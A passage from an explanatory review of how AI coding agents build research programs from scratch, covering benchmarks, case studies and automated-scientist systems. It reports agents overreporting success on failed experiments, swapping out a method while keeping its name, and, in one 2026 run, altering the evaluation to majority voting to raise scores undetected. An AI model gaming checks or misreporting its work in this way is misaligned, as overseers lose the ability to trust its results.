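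The larger problem is that the 72.4% human score covers only written code, and the people who earned it were working towards the full test, on which they scored 41.4%. They therefore had to spend some of their 48 hours running experiments, which earn no points in the code-only version. Most of the papers' original code had also been online for more than a year by then, and Starace and colleagues had warned that newer models might have learned from it.

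DeepCode's result is good evidence that by late 2025 an agent could write most of the code a paper calls for, about as well as a capable researcher. It does not show that the programs would reproduce the papers' findings. Checking that would require running them under the conditions of the full test, in which programs written by people earned 20.4% of the credit for running experiments and 8.9% of the credit for matching results.

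## Why building from scratch fails, and when it succeeds

An agent can write most of the code a paper calls for and still produce a program that gives wrong results. Benchmark scores measure how often this happens, but accounts of single projects are better evidence of why, because they record what went wrong at each step.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with little human help and no template. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, plans and evaluations, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. The system formed each idea by combining two published papers. For three of the four ideas, Trehan and Chopra also asked some of those papers' authors for comments.

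| Project | Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Teach players of a cooperative card game to work out an unfamiliar partner's signals | Failed during coding: two runs produced only simplified programs |
| Planning | Combine a method for planning ahead with a learned model of an unpredictable world | Failed at evaluation: the agent replaced the planning method, and the test was too easy |
| Perceptual loss | Train a model of the world on what a vision-language model perceives in an image, instead of on the pixels | Failed at evaluation: the baseline did not work |
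| Jailbreak detection | Detect prompts that try to defeat a chatbot's safety training by checking whether its answers are inconsistent | Published as a negative result |

The successful paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Its proposed detector missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts, so the AI system switched to studying why the method failed. Trehan and Chopra had picked this idea because it looked the easiest to carry out. It involved analysing chatbot answers and didn't require building a complicated model.

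Four projects are too few to show how common each kind of failure is, and the language models all date from 2025.

### Knowledge that papers leave out

A paper describes the final version of a method, but seldom the settings that the researchers tried and dropped, or how they could tell that a part was working. Trehan and Chopra found that the lack of this knowledge hurt their agents most in planning experiments and judging results, and less in writing code.

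The perceptual-loss project is an example. An author of one of the source papers told the researchers that this was one of the first things their team had tried, and that such a loss can miss the fine detail needed for control. Failed trials often go unpublished, so a language model has little chance to learn from them. Trehan and Chopra quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who noticed that papers in their field also rarely explain why an obvious strategy does not work.

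In the planning project, experts warned that the method would need a lot of computing power and be hard to debug. The agents still planned to fit it into six hours on one graphics processor. In its first hour of training, the program completed less than 1% of the required steps.

Even published code leaves out some of this knowledge. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. He pointed out to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody writes such a program from top to bottom. Programmers build it in chunks, and a reader of the finished code can't tell which part to write first.

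### Errors that leave the program running

Some mistakes in the planning project crashed the program, so the agent could read the error message and look for the cause. The perceptual-loss project had two serious mistakes that caused no crash.

Its baseline was Dreamer, an existing method in which a controller practises inside a learned model of its environment. One part of Dreamer, the critic, learns to predict future rewards. The agent's program gave the critic a reward of zero at every step instead of the real rewards, so the critic had nothing to learn from. The other parts kept learning, and training appeared to be under way. A single misplaced command also prevented the new loss from changing the model of the environment, so the program could not learn from the signal the project was meant to test.

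Like the dual-scale error in the 2024 case study, these mistakes were hard to see from the program's behaviour alone. A reference implementation makes them easier to find. Someone who runs a correct version of Dreamer on the same task can compare the rewards that reach the critic in each program and quickly notice a column of zeros.

An agent can also fix a visible problem by abandoning the method. When training in the planning project ran into time limits, Claude Code treated the slowness as a fault and replaced the planning method with a simpler, standard one. The new program ran and kept the original name, but it no longer tested the original idea. In this case, the evaluation agent noticed the mismatch.

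The agents often reported success when an experiment had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra traced part of this to the evaluation stage, which relied on the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs. They suspect that the agents overreport success because training rewards models for being agreeable.

### Comparisons with a broken baseline

The rebuilt Dreamer performed 95% below established benchmarks, but the system still used it as the baseline for testing its hypothesis. Such a comparison is useless. If a working baseline scores 800 points and the broken one scores 40, a new method that scores 60 looks 50% better, even though it is far worse than the method it is supposed to improve on. The new method may also share the baseline's faults, since researchers usually build it by modifying the same program.

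This baseline had problems besides zero rewards. Dreamer has to gather new experience as it learns, but the agents planned to give it a fixed set of recordings of random behaviour. The evaluation agent judged the comparison invalid only after the experiment had finished.

The agents could have used the original Dreamer program, which was written with TensorFlow, an older toolkit for neural networks. Because the instructions mentioned modern practice, the coding agent rewrote the program in PyTorch, a newer toolkit, and introduced many of the faults in the process.

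A comparison can also fail because the baseline is already too good. The planning project tested its method on FrozenLake, a simple game of crossing ice without falling into a hole. The baseline and the new method both avoided the holes almost perfectly, so the experiment could not show whether the new method was safer.

### Code unlike the training data

Language models learn common practices from millions of examples, and they tend to return to them when a project needs something else. In the Hanabi project, the coding agent kept installing a well-known but unmaintained library. The researchers told it to use another, but whenever the program failed for an unrelated reason, the agent treated the new library as the cause and switched back. In the jailbreak project, the agent at first handled a dataset as if it had only the standard two columns, ignoring a third that contained essential context.

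Karpathy had the same trouble with nanochat, and wrote most of it by hand. The program trains on eight graphics processors, which must combine their results after each step. Most PyTorch programs use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written a custom routine, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added unnecessary safety checks and used outdated commands. He concluded that agents were "not net useful" for this project and were generally poor at writing code that nobody had written before.

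The agents did help with one part of nanochat, the tokenizer, which splits text into the small units that a language model reads. Karpathy already had a Python version that was easy to understand, but wanted a faster one in Rust, an unfamiliar programming language. Karpathy let AI write some of the Rust code, and felt safer doing so because the code could be checked against the Python version and a set of tests.

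Karpathy's opinion of agents changed within months. By January 2026 he considered them a "net huge improvement", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In February he wrote, in a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his programming blog, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Work on nanochat itself improved more slowly. Earlier in February, Karpathy had said that open-ended attempts to have agents improve the program "basically failed". gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026) recounts that one agent named the wrong setting as the best, although its own table showed the right one. A more structured attempt succeeded a month later. Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) reports that agents ran 700 experiments in two days. According to the newsletter Latent Space, they found about 20 changes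 that together cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. These agents started from a working program and had a clear score to improve, so their success is not evidence about building from scratch.

In November 2026 Karpathy used Claude Opus 5.5 to build an interactive map of the United States from 31 public data sources. The work took seven hours and produced about 45,000 lines of code, more than five times the length of nanochat. IBTimes UK's *AI Superstar Andrej Karpathy Lets Claude Write 45,000 Lines of Code* notes that the map left out some states and territories. Karpathy had joined Anthropic, which makes Claude, in May 2026, so his praise is less independent than the earlier criticism. The project shows that length alone no longer stops an agent. It is weaker evidence that agents can write unusual code, because programmers often work with maps and public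 datasets.

### Rebuilding programs from a working copy

Agents have had much more success at building from scratch when they could consult a working version of the program. Epoch AI and METR, two research groups that measure AI capabilities, developed the 2026 benchmark *MirrorCode*, which tests agents on rebuilding 25 existing programs. These range from small utilities to interpreters and biology tools.

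The agent has the original program's documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It never sees the original code and has no internet access. If the documentation is unclear, the agent can run the original program on an input and check the output. It can also score its own program on the example tests any number of times.

Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program gives exactly the same output as the original on every test. An average of 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it cannot pass by memorising answers. Epoch AI scores the new program on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, so the new program cannot secretly call it.

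Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed only one of 2,001 tests, for a rarely used command, so they did not solve the task under the strict rule that every test must pass.

At launch, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 466* that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs.

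The target programs are open source, so the models had probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they showed signs of having memorised. Memorisation may still have helped, but it does not seem to explain most of the results.

Scores were far lower on *ProgramBench*, a similar benchmark in which agents must rebuild a program given only its compiled version and documentation. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, fully solved one of the 200 tasks and passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of the tasks. One possible reason is that MirrorCode supplies example tests and a tool for scoring against them, while agents in ProgramBench must come up with their own tests. But the two benchmarks also use different programs and scaffolds, so the comparison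 is only suggestive.

### The C compiler

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

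Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and feedback rather than on directing the agents. The agents worked without supervision, so the program that checked their work had to be "nearly perfect", or they would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added a system that rejected such changes.

At first, each agent could pick a different failing test and work on it alone. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, because building it is one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work.

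Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference implementation. A new test program used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it failed, the test program could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could now work on a different bug in a different file, until their compiler could handle every file.

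The finished compiler produces slower code than GCC does with all its optimisations turned off, and it needs GCC's help to start Linux on ordinary PC processors. The agents tried to write this part themselves, but their version produced more than 60 kilobytes of code, over Linux's limit of 32. Carlini tried hard to fix such problems and concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits.

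Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner concluded that AI is taking over rewriting and translation work, while design is becoming more important for people. When code is rewritten or translated, there is usually already a working program to check the result against.

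### Replicating four papers without their code

MirrorCode and the compiler project are software engineering. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) tested whether similar discipline works for research. They gave GPT-5.4, running in Codex, four papers on machine learning for physical systems and had it replicate each one three times without access to the authors' code.

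The researchers' workflow makes the agent list every claim it must reproduce and decide how to judge each one before it sees the result. The agent then works on one claim at a time. Separate programs check that each result comes from a recorded run, that the agent has linked its method to passages in the paper, and that it has not copied the paper's own figures. If the agent stops early, it receives up to ten further prompts to continue.

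All twelve attempts finished, and all 158 listed claims were marked as matched. Each attempt took between 1.2 and 13 hours. Hans and Bilionis then ran a stricter test on 13 numerical results, using fixed limits based on the accuracy reported in the papers. Over three attempts, 37 of 39 comparisons were within the limits. For a new attempt, their statistical model gives a more cautious 73% to 90% chance that a result would fall within the limit, depending on the paper.

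The papers left out many details. Two did not give the random seeds or the exact data points used in training, and another omitted the amount of noise added in one example. The agent had to guess such details, record each guess and test it. The guesses and random variation could change the results greatly. In one case, the error in an estimated quantity was 7.3% in the first attempt, 0.14% in the second and 0.014% in the third. All three counted as successes because the limit was 10%.

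The agent wrote both the list of claims and the rules for judging them, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Of three attempts at one paper, one listed 25 claims and the other two listed eight each. The two results that failed the stricter test had still counted as matches, including one with an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%. Three of the papers date from 2016 or 2017, so the model had probably seen code for their methods in training. The study had no comparison group without the workflow, so it cannot show how much the checks contributed.

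Even so, 37 of 39 is a strong result for work done without the authors' code. The subject matter probably helped. Several of the papers test whether a method can recover a known equation, so the agent could compare its answer with the true one.

### How far checks explain the results

These cases suggest that building from scratch succeeds when the specification is complete and each part can be checked. MirrorCode and the compiler fit this pattern well, since the agent could settle almost any question about correct behaviour by running an existing program. The perceptual-loss project used no such check, and its errors built up until the results were meaningless. But the projects also differed in their models, subjects and budgets, so comparisons within a single project are more informative.

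In the best example, the Linux kernel, the agents, their model and the goal stayed the same, and progress resumed when Carlini found a way to check a few files at a time. The nanochat tokenizer also suggests that checking matters, but Karpathy noted that models have a lot of Rust code to learn from, so familiarity could explain part of that success.

A complete specification seems to matter less than a good way to check the results. The physics papers left out details, but the agent could try different guesses and compare its results with the published ones. This works only if wrong guesses give visibly wrong results, and a loose tolerance such as 10% can let a mistake through.

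The agent must also use the checks available to it. Dreamer had public code and published scores, and comparing against either could have exposed the broken baseline before the main experiment began. In many of the failed RECLAIM runs, too, the agent never checked any part of its program against the paper. Hans and Bilionis's workflow forces the agent to make such comparisons, though its better results may also be due to stronger models and easier papers.

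Even good checks are not enough for the hardest programs, because a check can show that something is wrong but the agent still has to find a design that works. The agents could not meet the size limit for the Linux startup code, although it was exact and trivial to test. When MirrorCode launched, no model could solve its most complex tasks, even with a perfect copy to consult.

Checks may also affect models during training. In April 2026 Karpathy attributed the rapid progress in coding partly to training on tasks with automatic tests, where a model can practise and is rewarded for each success. If he is right, models are better at checkable work partly because they have practised it more, and adding a test to an unfamiliar research problem would not make up for the missing practice.

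For original research, a reference implementation can confirm that the baseline works, but no correct version of the new method exists yet. The jailbreak project managed without one because its programs were simple, and even there people had to notice that some of the output was degenerate. Trehan and Chopra recommend testing code on a small scale before the full run and judging results from raw logs. Researchers can use such tests to catch a reward that is always zero, but not to determine whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or a mistake in the code.

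## Systems that write or find their own starting code

Developers have tried four ways to avoid writing a template by hand for each topic. A system can write its own first program, assemble one from a library of tested parts, start from an earlier paper's published code, or draft a program together with the tests used to evaluate it.

### Tree search in the AI Scientist-v2

Yamada and colleagues designed the second version of the AI Scientist to start from a broad topic. The system first writes a proposal resembling a paper's abstract, searching the literature as it develops the idea. It then gives the proposal to a language model and instructs it to write a simple but working baseline that covers everything from data preparation to graphs.

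The system relies mainly on Hugging Face, a public library of datasets and models, for its data. One standard line of code downloads a dataset, often already split into training and test sets. Lu and colleagues list ten example datasets in the system's instructions. For data from elsewhere, people can store a copy and add directions for using it, so a little of the old template work remains.

First programs often fail, so the system makes many attempts and arranges them in a tree. Each node is one attempt, with its plan, program, results and graphs. The system runs each new program immediately, for at most an hour. If the program crashes, the system stores the error message and labels the node "buggy". If it finishes, the system draws graphs of the results, and a model that can read images checks them. The system also labels a node buggy if its graphs are misleading or unlabelled.

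The system then chooses several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it using the stored error. Otherwise, it tries to improve the working node that a language model judges most promising from its metrics, the course of its training and the quality of its graphs. Because the system can continue from another branch, an error it cannot fix does not have to end the project, as it could in 2024.

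The search has four stages.

| Stage | Task | Ends when | Maximum nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Write a minimal prototype | A prototype runs successfully | 21 |
| 2. Tuning | Find settings that make the prototype a solid baseline | Training settles down and the program works on at least two datasets | 12 |
| 3. Research agenda | Test the idea itself | The computing budget runs out | 12 |
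| 4. Ablation studies | Remove or change parts of the method to see which ones matter | The computing budget runs out | 12 |

After each stage, a language model selects the best node, and that node's program becomes the starting point for the next stage. The system also repeats the selected experiment with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary by chance. If the experiments in stage 3 finish well before their time limit, the system suggests making them more complex.

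The first two stages produce a program that runs, with settings that work, which a template used to provide. By stage 3 the system is roughly where the 2024 version began, except that nobody has checked the program. A language model generates comments on the code after each run, and these may identify some silent errors. But a program that runs and draws clear graphs can be classed as a working node even if it computes the wrong thing.

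### The workshop test

The team tested the system at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the team's three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in about the top 45%. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed in advance, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

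People chose which papers to submit but did not edit them. The system generated about forty ideas in two batches, and the team changed its instructions between batches to encourage more applied topics. The team picked three ideas, ran each several times with different random seeds, and submitted the best paper from each set. One criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, so people in effect checked the program after the experiment, whereas with a template they had checked it before. Yamada and colleagues wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, and left how often it does so for later work.

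The successful paper tested whether penalising large changes in a neural network's internal representation from one step of the input to the next would help it understand new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty brought no significant improvement. The system had originally proposed using established language benchmarks, followed by real translation and parsing tasks, but the paper's experiments used only synthetic arithmetic expressions.

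The team inspected the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, a serious fault in a study of generalisation. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to. One of the networks scored 100%, but the team's extra tests showed that this was mainly because the task was easy.

The workshop reviewers, who judged the written paper, asked for a better justification of the method, more types of network and a wider range of tasks. The overlap was discovered only in the code. A person preparing data for a template might have made the same mistake, but could have corrected it before any research began.

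### Papers with and without a template

The 2026 *Nature* article by Lu and colleagues includes automated review scores for papers from both versions. The language model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and papers produced with the newest models tested came close to borderline acceptance for a workshop.

These results do not show how much quality drops without a template. The article fits a single trend line through both kinds of paper, and each point on the chart averages only three results with a template or six without. The two versions also differ in search method and in how they form ideas. A fair test would give the same model the same topic and computing budget, with and without a template.

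A separate experiment suggests that more computing can partly make up for the lack of a template. Lu and colleagues varied the number of nodes in the template-free search, with 30 results at each setting, and found that paper scores rose as the search grew. In a larger search, the system had more chances to repair its program and more versions to choose from.

In a note released with the code, Sakana AI warns that v2 "doesn't necessarily produce better papers than v1", especially when a strong template exists. The blogger lovkush quotes the note in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*. The company says v1 has a high success rate and suits tasks with clear objectives, while v2 is more exploratory and succeeds less often. This admission is useful because the company was promoting v2, but the note contains no figures.

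The same blog post disputed that v2 was template-free. The published instructions for generating ideas still told the model to propose work it could do "starting from the provided codebase". In the released program, lovkush found that the idea generator passed code to the model. Two likely examples of this code were generic programs that load data and train a neural network. The post concluded that the claim to have eliminated human-written templates was false in the most literal sense, but that the code mattered much less than before because it was not tied to a research question.

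The post was based on a quick reading of one part of the program, and lovkush acknowledged that it might have missed something. It examined the file that handles ideas, but for the experiments, the model is instructed to write a baseline itself, starting with data preparation. So the evidence supports a narrower claim than the company's: people no longer had to write an experiment for each topic, but some human-written code could still influence the ideas.

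### Assembling experiments from tested parts

CodeScientist, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), writes a new program for each experiment but can draw on a library of working examples called codeblocks. Its developers tested it on research about AI agents in virtual environments, such as text-based games. The library had ten examples, including code to call a language model, build a simple agent, load a benchmark, draw a graph and compare results statistically.

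The library also guides the choice of ideas. In early trials, nearly all the system's ideas were too complex or too open-ended for it to implement. The final version therefore generates ideas that build on both a random pair of papers and summaries of the codeblocks. A planning step turns each idea into a detailed experiment and lists the codeblocks it needs. The system then writes, runs and repairs the program, first for a small pilot and then for the full experiment.

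The system generated about 2,000 ideas from a collection of 57 papers. An expert selected 50 that looked feasible and different from one another, and added a few sentences of advice to each. The system tried each idea five times. On average, a run cost $4.23 and took a little over two hours. Only 41% of the 250 runs finished successfully. Most of the others ran out of repair attempts or time.

The system flagged 19 results as possible discoveries. At least two of three outside researchers judged 13 of them to be minimally sound and at least incrementally novel. One of the system's developers then read the code and logs, reran the experiments with more samples and rejected seven of the 13, leaving six.

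One of the six discoveries was that a language model's confidence in its predictions about a virtual environment was only weakly related to their accuracy. The benchmark from the source paper was unavailable, so the system collected its own data by letting a random agent explore another environment. A second discovery was that a language model did poorly at choosing resistors that add up to a target value. These results go beyond small edits to an existing experiment, but Jansen and colleagues consider all six incremental.

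A library of tested parts makes a program more likely to run, but it does not guarantee a valid result. In one rejected experiment, an agent that built and verified a map of its knowledge appeared to beat an agent without the verification step, but in the code neither agent used its map and both picked actions at random. Three other effects disappeared with more samples. In six cases the baseline or the method itself was too simple. In several experiments the system chose to compare a new agent with random behaviour, although the library contained a standard agent that would have made a fairer baseline.

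People chose the papers, prepared the codeblocks, selected the ideas, commented on them and checked the results. In an early, fully automatic pilot, 100 ideas led to two discoveries that passed the internal review, a 2% success rate. The rate for the 50 selected ideas was 12%, but the pilot used an earlier version of the system and no outside reviewers. When the team repeated the main experiment without the expert's comments, the system found four of the same six discoveries. Chance could explain a difference this small, so selecting the ideas may have mattered more than commenting on them.

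### Building the library automatically

Someone still has to prepare the codeblocks. *CodeDistiller* (Jansen, Hassan and Narasimha, 2025) automates this step by turning public code repositories into short working examples. It first sorts a repository's files by type and rates their relevance. A language model then reads the most relevant files and writes a program that demonstrates the repository's main function. The system runs the program, and a language model judges the output and requests repairs, usually for at most eight rounds.

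The researchers tried this on 250 materials science repositories, drawn at random from 3,802 that used common software in the field. An expert with a graduate degree in materials science checked a sample of the results.

| Model | Success according to the system | Correct according to the expert | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 26% | $0.09 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 61% | $0.70 |
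| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 74% | $1.71 |

The expert checked 50 repositories on which all three models had reported success, and the researchers scaled the results up to the full set. Repositories that even the weakest model seemed to handle were probably easier than average, so the expert figures may be too high, but they still show a large difference in reliability. Of the 50 examples that each model reported as correct, the expert accepted about 49 from Claude and only 21 from GPT-OSS. A library built automatically with the weaker model would therefore contain many faulty examples.

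To test whether the examples help with research, the team gave CodeScientist 60 materials science problems. In one condition it had only general examples from the field, and in the other it also had the relevant CodeDistiller example. Both versions produced an answer to 50 of the problems. Jansen and colleagues report that the extra examples made the experiments more accurate, complete and sound.

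The improvements were often in data and methods. For a problem on toxicity, the version without the extra example made up a dataset by copying 20 hand-picked molecules, while the version with it used a real collection of 6,258 compounds. In a simulation of a material, the version without the example used a generic formula for the forces between atoms, and the material shrank by a physically impossible 80% to 93%. The version with the example used a model designed for materials and got physically reasonable changes.

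The test favoured CodeDistiller because the team wrote the problems around the main functions of the chosen repositories and gave the system the right example each time. In ordinary research, the system would have to find that example in a large library.

Even so, the result differs from that of DeepCode, the paper-replication system, where searching for related code made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. CodeScientist used the same model here, and the examples did help, possibly because the model's training covered specialised scientific software less well than common machine learning code. If so, existing code will matter most in the fields that language models' training covers least well.

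### Starting from a published paper

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai et al., 2025) describes a system that uses a published paper and its public code as a template, much as a new research student might start from a paper and code provided by a supervisor. The system looks for the paper's limitations, proposes an improvement, tests it and writes up the results. It uses coding agents that can handle programs spread over many files.

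AI reviewers scored its papers higher than those of earlier fully automated systems, but the comparison is uneven because a published method with its full code is a much stronger starting point than a topic alone. The developers' own checks and reviews from the Agents4Science conference also found important limitations, and the team warned of risks in using such systems directly.

A later experiment shows how much a system can do with this kind of start. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) gave Sakana AI's newest system the source text and public code of the paper *Doc-to-LoRA*. The paper's method trains a network to convert a document into small adjustments to a language model, so that the model can answer questions about the document without rereading it. The method converts long documents in pieces and then combines the adjustments, which can mix up facts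 from different pieces.

The test documents contained up to four hidden numbers, and each question asked for one of them. The data, the evaluation and the underlying language model were fixed, and each experiment had three hours on one graphics processor. In the best-described run, redesigning the network or changing its training never raised accuracy above 51.7%. Accuracy rose to 90.8% when the system weighted the pieces of text according to the question. Two further changes, to how the program splits and trims the text, raised it to 98.0%.

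The system sensibly concluded that the difficulty lay in choosing the right piece, not in the size of the network. This is more than tuning a setting, and it shows that existing code need not limit a system to trivial edits. But the result comes from one artificial task, and Lange and colleagues say future work should test whether it generalises.

### Drafting the program and the evaluator

The Agentic Scientist, released in October 2026, can also start from a written brief. Before any research begins, it needs an initial program to serve as the baseline and an evaluator that checks and scores each new version. A second, optional evaluator tests the winning program at the end. A written contract specifies what the system may change and how the evaluation works. People can prepare all this by hand or let agents draft it, in the following order:

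1. A design agent turns the brief into an experimental design, which fixes the method, the computing budget and the evaluation procedures.
2. A separate agent reviews the design and repairs any problems.
3. A drafting agent writes the initial program, the evaluators and the contract, fixes the software versions and collects the data.
4. Automatic checks confirm that the contract is valid and that the evaluators work in short trial runs.
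5. A language model judges whether the code is faithful to the intended science, and whether the two evaluators are independent and use different data.
6. When the system runs in an isolated software environment, the initial program must also complete the full workload.

If a draft fails a check, an agent repairs it, and only drafts that pass every check go forward. The instructions also forbid the drafting agent to quietly replace a required dataset or method with a synthetic substitute. If it cannot get the real one, it must stop and report the problem. This rule addresses a weakness of earlier systems, such as the use of invented molecules in the toxicity experiment.

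The checks should catch many of the faults described so far. A full-length run exposes a program that works only at small scale, and separate data for the final test makes it harder to succeed by fitting the first evaluator. But a silent error, such as the missing rewards in the rebuilt Dreamer baseline, could pass all the automatic checks. The system would then depend on a language model to find it by reading the code.

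The system cannot yet draft tasks reliably. Lange and colleagues say it can draft simple ones, such as packing circles into a space, but may fail to produce a program, evaluators and contract that fit together for larger ones. They also say it lacks a dependable way to turn the research literature into strong, up-to-date baselines.

### Results from prepared tasks

For its main evaluation, the team therefore prepared five machine learning tasks by hand and tested 14 combinations of language model and coding tool on each, for a total of 70 research projects. The table describes the paper with the highest automated review score for each task.

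| Task | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimiser (a network that trains other networks) | ELO, a published method | Near chance on the final dataset, with a small advantage that came mostly from one avoided failure |
| World model (predicts the next frames of a game) | TinyWorlds, a public program | 49% less prediction error, tested on one game |
| Sparse autoencoder (breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features) | A standard design | 29% to 54% less reconstruction error, but about 40 times slower to fit and worse on another measure |
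| Predictions from tables of data | The first stage of a published training method | Balanced accuracy rose from 0.606 to 0.778, while ordinary accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.766 |
| Choosing settings for other programs | A local search method | A different kind of optimiser, with the largest gains on complex mixtures of settings |

The final tests and follow-up experiments revealed drawbacks that a single score would have hidden. They also showed that the best-reviewed paper on learned optimisers described a method that barely worked on new data. Across all 70 projects, task performance correlated moderately with review scores (0.44).

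In another project, the system designed an optimiser that matched or beat CMA-ES, a widely used method, on five of seven robot control tasks that were not used in the search. The team has added the optimiser to a public software library.

One paper also went through outside peer review, and the 2026 conference on artificial life, ALIFE, accepted it as a talk. The paper extended an old method for training neural networks without the usual backward pass of errors. People chose the topic, baseline and benchmarks, set the conditions that a valid solution must meet, and prepared the later experiments in robot control and games. They also verified the results and toned down some claims. Before submission they added text equal to 17.5% of the draft and deleted 10.7%. The acceptance is therefore evidence that the system is a useful assistant, but little evidence of what it could do from a brief alone.

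### Ablations and a gap in the rules

The team studied the system's design by having it improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems, a task with a clear score. The starting program was a reworked version of published code. The best run raised accuracy on the validation problems from about 52.7% to 71.9%. On a test set the system never saw during the search, the best programs reached up to 68.0%, compared with 47.8% for the starting program.

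Much of this progress came from combining known techniques, which the system could have found through web search or learned in training. It selected and rebuilt them successfully but did not invent new ones.

Using two parallel agents instead of one cut the time to reach a comparable score by more than half. Using four brought no further gain, perhaps because the agents concentrated on similar small improvements. Letting agents share their findings sped up the search and helped the weaker agent, but final scores did not differ significantly from those of agents working separately. In the five-task comparison, the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of coding tool.

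These experiments, with three runs per setting, suggest that the scaffold mainly speeds up the search. They do not measure how much the drafting checks help, because people had prepared the task.

The instructions for the same task asked for better training but did not say that the evaluation had to stay the same. In two of three runs with one combination of model and tool, the agent changed the program to answer each test question by majority vote over several answers, while the baseline gave only one. This raised the score without improving the training method. Neither the evaluator nor the system's checklists caught the change, and the researchers discovered it when they inspected the programs by hand.

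### Where the dependence has gone

The systems differ in how much of a template's content they still get from people.

| System | People provide | The system writes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, 2024 | A complete experiment, with data, baseline and metric | Changes to the experiment |
| AI Scientist-v2 | A topic and suggested datasets | The first program, baseline and metric |
| CodeScientist | Papers, tested code examples, a choice of ideas and short comments | The experiment and its baseline |
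| Agentic Scientist, prepared tasks | The initial program, evaluators and rules | New methods, extra baselines and ablations |
| Agentic Scientist, drafted tasks | A written brief | The initial program and evaluators, followed by the research |

An automated scientist no longer needs a person to write a starting program for every topic. The AI Scientist-v2 had shown this by 2025, with language models much weaker than today's. But these systems still depend on a sound starting program, whoever writes it, because they all get a program working first and then build on it. Each stage of the AI Scientist-v2 starts from a program selected in the previous stage, so an error in the first stage can pass into the baseline, the new method and the ablations.

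A human-written template provided a program and some assurance that a person had checked it. Language models have become much better at writing the program, but the assurance is harder to replace. The overlapping data and the unused maps, for example, were faults in programs that ran normally, and people found them by reading the code. Those cases involved older models, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But the altered evaluation happened in 2026, with recent models and on a task that experts had prepared. An evaluator that a system writes for itself could easily have similar gaps, and no person would have thought about them beforehand.

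The Agentic Scientist's most impressive results also come from tasks where people supplied working code or prepared the evaluation. This does not prove that the preparation was necessary, because the team did not run the same large task twice, once from code written by people and once from code the system drafted. That comparison would most directly test how much the system still depends on human preparation. The best evidence available is the team's statement that drafting may fail on larger tasks, and developers have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own system.

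People's work has shifted from programming to specification, as Lange and colleagues also observe, but writing a specification can still take a lot of work. The instructions for the learned optimiser name an exact version of the ELO code and fix the number of training images, the random seeds, the time limits and the scoring formula. They also define how to count failed runs, so that a method cannot improve its average by crashing on the hard cases. A system that could reliably write these rules from a short brief would remove most of the setup work that a template once required, but someone would still need to decide whether the rules measure the right thing.

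## Why automated research stays close to known work

A system that writes its own starting program can still spend its whole budget on small variations of familiar methods. Some of this narrowness arises because the system builds new ideas on earlier ones and a fixed score rewards small edits to a program that already works. The rest comes from how the researcher decides, when a question has no score, which ideas deserve a serious test and when to give one up.

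### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

The agents that sped up the training of Karpathy's small language model in March 2026 used a setup named autoresearch, which has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. The second is the training program, about 630 lines long, in which the agent may change anything from the learning rate to the network's design. The third contains instructions that a person writes in plain English.

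Guides from Data Science Dojo and VibeCodeHQ describe how the loop works:

1. The agent reads the instructions and the whole training program.
2. It runs the unmodified program once to get a baseline score.
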